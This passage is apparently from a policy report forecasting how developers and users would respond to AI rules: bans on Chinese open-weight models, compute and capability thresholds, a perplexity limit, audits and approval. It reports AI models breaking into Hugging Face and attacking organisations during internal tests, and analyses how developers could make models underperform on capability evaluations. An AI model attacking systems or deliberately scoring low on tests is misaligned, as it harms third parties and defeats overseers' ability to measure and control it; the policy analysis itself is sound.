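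Less determined people may switch to a permitted alternative. When British internet providers blocked pirate sites, some users moved to legal services. If Hugging Face removed Chinese models, many students and hobbyists would probably choose another model instead of looking for the Chinese ones on a foreign site. This prediction deserves moderate confidence, and it would be wrong if surveys a year later found that just as many of them were using Chinese models. The prediction that skilled criminals would still get copies is much more certain. Evidence that they had switched to weaker models because of the ban would count against it.

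A ban on downloading all open-weight models is unlikely. An expert at the Council on Foreign Relations said that nobody in Washington was pushing to ban open-weight models in general, and that the debate was about Chinese models.

### Limits on hosting and business use

A ban on commercial hosting and business use would probably change American behaviour more than any other rule considered here. Export controls kept strong encryption out of ordinary products for years while volunteers shared it freely, and cryptocurrency exchanges blocked Tornado Cash addresses soon after the sanctions. American cloud companies are as easy to identify and sue as those software makers and exchanges were. Airbnb told Reuters that it runs Chinese models only through approved US-based service providers, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). A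 rule on those providers would therefore affect Airbnb without anyone inspecting its software.

Large hosts would probably drop banned models within weeks, and most large businesses within a year. DoorDash estimated that replacing one deeply embedded model would take six months. Confidence in this prediction should be high if no court suspends the rule. The prediction would be wrong if a major American cloud company were still selling access to a banned model three months after the rule took effect.

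It is less clear what would count as a Chinese model. Anysphere built its Composer 2 coding model on a version of Kimi, and Thomson Reuters says it "substantially retrained" the Qwen model it uses. A rule that covered only the original models would give companies a reason to retrain them just enough to fall outside the definition, much as Nvidia designed chips to fit below the export limits. If the rule covered every descendant, a business might break the law by buying software without knowing which model was inside. Companies would probably do some redesigning to avoid the definition, though nobody can say how much. This prediction would be wrong if companies switched to models with no Chinese ancestry even where the rule allowed retrained Chinese models.

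Opponents of restrictions worry that users would hide their use of the models. Airbnb and DoorDash could give Congress detailed figures because they were doing nothing illegal. After a ban, a start-up that depended on a cheap Chinese model would have reason to hide the model's origin, rent it from a foreign host, or buy a product that contained it under another name. Officials would then learn less about any security flaws, which could be serious. The cybersecurity company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe vulnerabilities when a request mentioned topics that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive.

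The House report weakens this objection because the committees found that much of today's legal use is already hard to track. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so there were no purchases to count. The earlier cases suggest that hidden use would grow mostly among small companies and foreign sellers, since large public companies have auditors and employees who might report a violation. Some use would continue in secret, but probably far less than the ban would stop.

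Supporters of a business ban can answer that it doesn't have to stop every private download. If the aim is to keep American companies from depending on Chinese developers, a hobbyist with a copy of Qwen hardly matters. Similarly, the ban on circumvention tools had some value for the film studios even though DeCSS was easy to find.

Amodei is also right that criminals would ignore a business ban, but a ban that did nothing about biological weapons could still reduce dependence. It would raise costs for companies that chose Chinese models because they were cheap. The law firm Mishcon de Reya warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies without stopping sophisticated attackers. Lawmakers who want a ban should therefore defend it as a way to reduce dependence, and show that this is worth the higher prices.

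### Purchasing rules and disclosure

A ban on Chinese models in federal contract work would be easier to pass and enforce than a ban on all business use. Contractors who want the government's money would mostly comply, just as DVD manufacturers kept to their licence because they needed the decryption keys. Confidence in this prediction should be high for direct contractors and lower for their suppliers, who may not know which model a product contains. Even the government has had trouble with this. A US government website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations. If audits two years after a ban still found Chinese models throughout contractors' own systems, the prediction about direct contractors would be wrong.

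The effect on the wider market is uncertain. A contractor might drop Chinese models for all its customers, much as many computer companies sold one weakly encrypted product everywhere in the 1990s. But the Clipper chip attracted few buyers outside the government, even though the government bought it in quantity. The outcome depends on whether American substitutes are almost as good and cheap. These include Nvidia's Nemotron and Reflection AI's Beam, but the House report concludes that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative at the price customers want. Companies are therefore unlikely to adopt American models widely outside government work unless those models improve.

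The administration has also discussed requiring companies that use Chinese models to disclose it on their websites. The e-mail notices for encryption code suggest that people will comply with a reporting duty that takes little effort. But programmers did not risk embarrassment by e-mailing the Commerce Department, and officials intend this disclosure to discourage use. Some companies would publish reassurances about American servers, and others would quietly switch models. There is too little evidence to say which would be more common.

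### Testing before release

Supporters of equal safety duties argue that openness is no reason to exempt a developer. A model that could help someone make a dangerous virus is no safer because it is free, and a developer who discovers the risk after publishing the weights cannot take them back. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposes testing all AI models, including Chinese ones, and allowing only those that pass onto the American market. Amodei also wants tests for open and closed models, with an exemption for less capable ones from start-ups and universities.

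The signers of the July letter prefer protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", and they think openness improves safety because more people can look for faults. But that scrutiny comes after publication, when it is too late to withdraw a dangerous model. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, suspects that large closed developers want rules that would burden their competitors. His concern is reasonable for tests that only a rich company could afford, but exempting less capable models would address much of it. The argument for equal duties is therefore stronger for the most capable models. The current American framework does nearly the opposite by offering reviews for closed models, which a developer could still switch off.

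A September finding in the House report makes the question more urgent. An American AI developer reported that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Because people can remove an open model's safeguards, testers would have to judge it by what it could do without them.

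American developers would probably comply with mandatory tests if the standards were clear and decisions were quick. Companies accepted the one-time review of encryption products in 2000, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Confidence in this prediction is moderate because none of the earlier cases involved testing a model before publication. The prediction would be wrong if a leading American developer published weights without the required tests.

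Some developers might withdraw from places with demanding rules. In 2024 Meta's licence for the versions of Llama 3.2 that could interpret images excluded people and companies based in the European Union. Apple similarly withdrew a feature in Britain, but a licence does not stop Europeans from obtaining a copy of the model.

Chinese developers have less reason to cooperate. Exclusion from the American market is a weak threat when large American users pay them nothing, although new licences require some large users to negotiate separate agreements, according to the House report. Amodei admits that testing would have to be global, and hopes China would see that preventing biological attacks is in its own interest. If Moonshot or Alibaba submitted its next leading model to American testers before publishing it, that would be evidence against this pessimistic forecast.

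### Liability for distributors

Congress could make websites and cloud companies pay for harm caused by the models they distribute. After the Supreme Court's decision in *Cox*, Congress would have to say so explicitly, since a vague threat of lawsuits would probably change little.

An explicit law with large damages would probably make distributors remove more models than the law required. After the sanctions on Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency mixer, some financial websites turned away people who had been sent money from it without asking. Hugging Face would similarly find it easier to delete a suspect model than to investigate who had trained it and from what. Users could still get models from ModelScope, so the removals might mostly hurt small American developers whose harmless models were built on Chinese ones.

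Distributors sometimes resist, as GitHub did when it restored youtube-dl after first removing it, so confidence in the forecast should be moderate. The forecast would be wrong if, a year after such a law took effect, the main American sites still offered most of their Chinese models and had removed only those for which there was specific evidence of danger.

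## What the cases predict for compute and capability thresholds

The main AI safety laws in Europe, California and New York apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. The history of limits on computers and chips suggests that large developers will mostly obey these laws, that some smaller ones will train just below the threshold, and that lawmakers will have to keep changing it. A threshold based on what a model can do is closer to what lawmakers care about, but it gives developers a reason to want their models to score low on capability tests.

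### The thresholds in force

| Law | Compute threshold | Additional test | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Commission can designate other models | "Without undue delay" | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Full duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | 15 days | January 2026 |
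| New York RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same revenue test | 72 hours | January 2027 |

The European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is only a presumption. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the test is whether a model has "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes that a model above the threshold does. The Act defines those capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the standard rises as those models improve.

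Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), a developer that expects to cross the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, often before training starts, because companies reserve computers in advance. The developer can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it has to supply the evidence and meet the extra duties in the meantime. Good safeguards don't count as an argument, because the Commission considers that the model still poses the risk.

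A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes responsible for it as a developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, and the model poses systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that officials will base enforcement on them.

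California's SB 53 counts compute from both the original training run and the developer's later training, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a database of AI laws. Companies above both the compute and revenue thresholds must publish a safety framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They must also publish a report with each new model and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. Developers with less revenue have lighter duties.

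The bill New York's legislature first passed covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations if the computing cost more than $100 million, and models distilled from them at a cost of more than $5 million, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and negotiated changes. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version follows California's definition of covered models. That definition has no distillation clause. New York's fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act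 for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

### Estimating training compute

For many language models, a developer can estimate training compute (*C*) from the number of weights (*P*) and the number of tokens (*D*), the short pieces of text a model learns from:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

The computer performs about two operations per weight to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. The Commission's source for this formula is a 2020 paper led by Jared Kaplan, who is now at Anthropic.

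Suppose a model has 100 billion weights and is trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training it requires 6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the European threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, the same model requires 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is over the European threshold but far below the American one.

The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 per cent. A developer that honestly reports 9 × 10²⁴ might therefore have used as much as 1.17 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold.

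Developers can also estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the top speed of each chip and the share of that speed they achieve. At half its top speed of 989 trillion operations a second, one Nvidia H100 would take about 5.6 million hours to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. A cluster of 10,000 would take about 23 days.

The Commission offers the simple formula only for "dense" models, which use all their weights for every token. Moonshot's Kimi K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights for each token. A model like it would reach 10²⁵ FLOP after about 16 trillion tokens if only the weights in use are counted, but after 0.6 trillion if all of them are. The choice of which weights to count can therefore greatly change when a model is judged to have reached the threshold. The first method is right, because the legal threshold is based on operations the computer actually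 performed.

### How developers have responded

In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that gives developers a recognised way to show they comply with the AI Act. Euronews (2025) reported that some 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Anthropic. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticised the rest of the code for "overreach", according to TechInformed. No Chinese company was among the first signers, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot were still not on the list a year later.

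Meta refused to sign any part of the EU's AI code of practice, claiming that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI". It still has to obey the AI Act, but must find its own way to show that it does (MLex, *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice*, 2025). Companies that signed could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025). The signatures are therefore good evidence that most large Western developers want an easy relationship with the regulator, but weak evidence that they test their models well.

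Some companies have kept products out of Europe. The clearest case is Meta's 2024 licence for the Llama 3.2 models that interpret images, but Meta blamed the unpredictability of European regulation in general, so the case is weak evidence of how companies respond to the compute threshold. Outsiders also cannot easily judge how well developers obey the duty to notify, because developers notify the Commission and not the public.

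California lawmakers wrote in SB 53 that the major developers had already made publishing safety frameworks an industry practice. Much of the compliance with the law therefore resembles Russia's compliance with the Kyoto Protocol, because the companies had already done most of what the law requires. The law adds penalties for companies that break their own frameworks or mislead the public about them, but a company can rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

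Lobbying had more effect on the rules than evasion did. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a California bill that covered only the largest and most expensive models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because it left out smaller models that might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as the less strict successor. A draft of SB 53 would have required outside audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, but the final law does not require them.

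The EU has only begun to enforce its rules. The Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines since 2 August 2026, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Officials prefer to start with private discussions and use formal powers if those fail, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

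The first test came from accidents during AI companies' own experiments. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations. In October the Commission asked both companies for information, and as of 6 December it was still assessing their replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December or January.

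Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies, because it exempts research. The Commission can answer that a model's life begins with its main training run under its guidelines, and that developers must manage systemic risks from then on. That reading is reasonable for a model a company intends to sell, but a court could still decide that an internal test is research.

The reporting duty in California's SB 53 would probably have missed most of these incidents too. It covers an incident if someone is hurt, if a catastrophic risk causes actual harm, or if a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A break-in that injured nobody and did less than $1 billion in damage would not meet the first two conditions, and whether it met the third would be easy to dispute.

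### Bunching, disputes and revision

Nvidia's H20 chip scored 32 points below the limit that would have required the company to notify the US government before selling it to China. AI developers have less reason to stay just below a threshold. Staying below its limit gave Nvidia easier access to a huge market, whereas a developer that keeps training below 10²⁵ FLOP avoids some testing and paperwork but gets a weaker model.

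The leading companies will therefore keep training well above the threshold, and any bunching just below it should come from medium-sized developers and from companies that modify existing models. There is little sign of bunching so far. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably pass the European threshold within months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*), but the Commission could not yet impose fines at that time.

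Confidence in this prediction is only moderate. The prediction would be wrong if, by the end of 2028, published estimates showed at least as many models between 10²⁵ and 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP as between 7 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP. Companies would find it harder to avoid the revenue test in the American laws by splitting up, because the laws count the revenue of all affiliates together. But a new company that had spent billions of dollars on training and sold almost nothing would escape the most extensive duties.

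Arguments about which compute counts are more certain. Developers must include the compute used to generate private training data, even data they discarded, but can leave out compute used for safety tests and failed experiments. They must also add the compute behind any existing weights they merge into a model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that the one-third rule applies only to other companies, so the original developer cannot restart the count by calling a retrained model new.

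Other companies can modify a model more extensively without becoming its legal developer. Two of them could do so in turn, each using 30 per cent of the original compute. A company that doesn't know the original figure may also face a stricter limit than one that does. For a model that took 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the one-third limit is 4 × 10²⁴ for a company that knows this and 3.3 × 10²⁴ for one that doesn't.

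These disputes will probably end in private correspondence with regulators more often than in court, because the Act lets developers contest a classification and large companies prefer to negotiate. This prediction would be wrong if the Commission received few challenges by the end of 2028 even though dozens of models had crossed the threshold.

The thresholds will also need regular revision, as the American limits on computer exports did. The AI Act requires the Commission to update its threshold when necessary, and a review was among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The threshold was still 10²⁵ as of late July. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes every year from 2027, but the legislature has to pass them, which could cause delays like the one that followed when Congress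 wrote the old computer measure into law.

Whether the threshold should rise or fall over time depends on which models the law is meant to cover. A threshold for the most advanced models should rise as companies train bigger ones, but a threshold for dangerous models may have to fall, because better methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute. The computer limits of the 1990s had the same problem, since older machines remained useful for military work.

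The Commission will probably raise its threshold above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028, because supervising dozens of ordinary models would waste a small office's time. It could then designate dangerous models below the new threshold individually. Confidence in this prediction is moderate, because the Commission could instead keep the current threshold and excuse most models one by one.

### What a count of training compute misses

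Under recital 111 of the AI Act (reproduced by Mishcon de Reya), thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's abilities and risks. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) lists more efficient training, distillation and reinforcement learning as reasons to doubt that compute is a strong predictor.

When a developer distills a larger model into a smaller one, the Commission counts the computation that the larger model uses to generate private training data, but not the computation used to train the larger model. Suppose a developer trains a model with 20 billion weights on 5 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10²³ FLOP. A larger model, which uses a trillion weights per token, generates 200 billion of those tokens. This takes about two operations per weight per token, or 4 × 10²³ FLOP. The total is 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold, even if the larger model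 took 10²⁶ to train. New York's original bill would have covered some models like this.

A developer that secretly distils a competitor's hosted model is supposed to count the computation that produced the answers. But it doesn't know how many weights the competitor's model uses, which is a further obstacle to counting, or a convenient excuse for not doing so.

Reinforcement learning, which usually comes after the main training run, rewards a model for results, such as solving a problem or completing a task. Both the Commission and California count the compute the original developer uses for it, so a model can cross a threshold months after its release. Compute thresholds are weak here because a fairly small amount of this training can greatly improve one skill. Someone could train an open-weight model to be much better at hacking with far less than a third of the original compute.

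Users can also get more from a model by using more computation when they run it, such as by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. Kimi K3 completed a simulated network break-in in one of ten attempts. If each attempt has an independent one-in-ten chance of success, 20 attempts give an 88 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88). Ten attempts are too few for a precise estimate, and real defenders might notice the early failures. But a training threshold applies to the model in the same way however many attempts its user can pay for.

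Compute thresholds are still useful because they exempt thousands of small developers without anyone having to test their models. They work better for deciding which models officials should look at first than for judging whether a model is safe.

### Tests of ability

A capability threshold depends heavily on who runs the test. Under SB 53, each large developer chooses its own danger levels, tests its own models and publishes a summary. The developer must describe how it uses outside evaluators, but it does not have to let them make the final decision. In Europe, the Commission can run its own evaluations. LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings* describes draft rules for giving evaluators access to models and for choosing independent experts.

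Developers want their models to look as capable as possible in advertisements, but they want low scores when high ones bring legal duties. A European developer can escape the duties for systemic risk by showing that its model isn't among the most advanced, and the Commission asks it to supply test results as evidence. The developer could get a low score without lying by giving the model less time, fewer tools or a single attempt at each task. By the calculation above, a model that breaks into a network in one attempt out of ten would probably fail a test that allowed one attempt and pass a test that allowed 20.

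Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for a particular result. Volkswagen, for example, programmed its diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them. An AI developer could similarly train a model to do badly on published test questions without making it any less dangerous.

Secret test questions, independent testers and tests of the model with its safeguards removed would help. So would requiring the developer to show that it had tried hard to get the model to perform well. These measures need skilled evaluators, and the Commission admits that there are not yet enough of them and that their methods may be inconsistent. It also put off work on the criteria for systemic risk in 2026, according to LexisNexis.

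If a low score brings a real legal advantage, developers' own tests will probably produce lower scores than independent tests of the same models. Confidence in this prediction is fairly high because developers control so many details of their tests. If independent evaluators used equally generous methods on a set of at least ten models and got scores no higher than the developers reported, that would be evidence against it.

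### The perplexity proposal

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity as the measure.

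Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each token, gives a probability to the one that actually comes next. For *n* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ:

perplexity = 1 ÷ (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the square root of their product is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse of that, 4. This is the same average uncertainty as a choice among four equally likely tokens. A better predictor has a lower perplexity, so a limit would be a perplexity that companies agreed not to go below.

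The measure is attractive because a computer can calculate it quickly from any new text, without a human judge. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (Kaplan et al., 2020) also found that prediction improves in a regular way as training compute grows, so a company could forecast roughly when it would reach a limit.

In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Kaplan published his company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected it to push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

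That last objection is the strongest. A model that learns by trial and error to break into networks becomes more dangerous without necessarily getting better at predicting the text of a newspaper article. A company that had reached the limit could therefore keep making its model more capable without improving the model's predictions. Nvidia did something comparable when it designed the A800 chip.

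Kaplan works for Anthropic, a competitor that might gain or lose from any agreed limit, but his argument doesn't depend on trusting the company. If companies adopted a binding perplexity limit, those near it would probably shift their spending to reinforcement learning within a year. They may already be moving that way, so only a faster shift would count as an effect of the limit. The prediction would be wrong if scores on practical tasks levelled off along with perplexity. Adding independent tests of hacking and biology would make the limit harder to game, but the proposal would lose much of the simplicity that makes it attractive.

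### Reporting, outside testing and approval

The duties a company faces after crossing a threshold will affect its behaviour more than the threshold itself. American politicians are considering duties ranging from hiring an auditor to waiting for permission.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose auditors before they know what the auditors must check.

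Three proposals in Congress would go further, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in place. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties without anyone intending it. None had become law by 4 December.

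Companies will comply most readily with duties to publish documents. Most already publish something similar, and doing so takes little effort, just as it took programmers little effort to e-mail notices about encryption code. The largest American developers will very likely publish the required frameworks and model reports on time. This prediction would be wrong if two or more of them released major models without the reports during 2027.

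Developers will probably report few incidents that the public doesn't already know about, because they decide for themselves whether an event meets the narrow definition of an incident, and reporting one may embarrass them. California must publish an anonymised summary of incident reports every year from January 2027. This prediction would be wrong if the first two summaries contained many serious incidents that had not reached the press.

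Outside testing will probably get high compliance too, but its effect will depend on who chooses the tester. All six companies in the accord should have auditors by early 2027, because breaking a public promise to the president would be more trouble than signing a contract with an auditor. But a company that picks and pays its own auditor can avoid a strict one, so audits under the accord will rarely delay a release. Confidence in this prediction is moderate. Two or more public cases in 2027 of a company postponing a model over an auditor's objections would count against it.

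Tests run by government evaluators would be harder to influence and would probably delay more releases. Companies would still cooperate if the tests were quick. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who supports compulsory tests, would even let the government block unsafe releases.

Approval is the most demanding duty, but a company that sells access to a hosted model would find it very hard to evade, because it cannot secretly offer a product to millions of people. Anthropic obeyed the June 2026 order within hours even though the government's legal case was weak. In China, public AI services must pass a security assessment and register before they open, and more than 700 models had done so by the end of 2025, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. The registrations show that companies will accept such a process to reach a large market, but not that the process made the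 models safer.

An American approval rule would need a firmer legal basis than the June order had. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that courts would probably allow one, but that Congress would have to give an agency clear authority. It also warns that normal rule-making may be too slow for AI. If an agency took a year to judge each model, companies would have a strong argument for weakening the law, much as computer makers did when ordinary machines exceeded the export limits.

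If Congress passed such a rule, large American developers would almost certainly wait for approval before selling access to a covered model. This prediction would be wrong if one of them made an unapproved model available to the public for more than a few days without a court's permission.

The more likely form of evasion is to delay the release and use the model anyway. A developer could keep an unapproved model inside the company for months and use it to write code and help train the next one. The incidents that led to the European inquiry happened during internal tests, so a rule that applied only from release would have come too late to prevent them. Developers would probably lengthen this period of private use if approval were slow. This prediction deserves moderate confidence, and it would be wrong if the usual gap between finishing a model and releasing it grew by no more than the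 time the regulator took. The SAFE AI Act proposes placing government evaluators inside the companies, where they could see such use. California's summaries of internal risk would give officials a more limited view.
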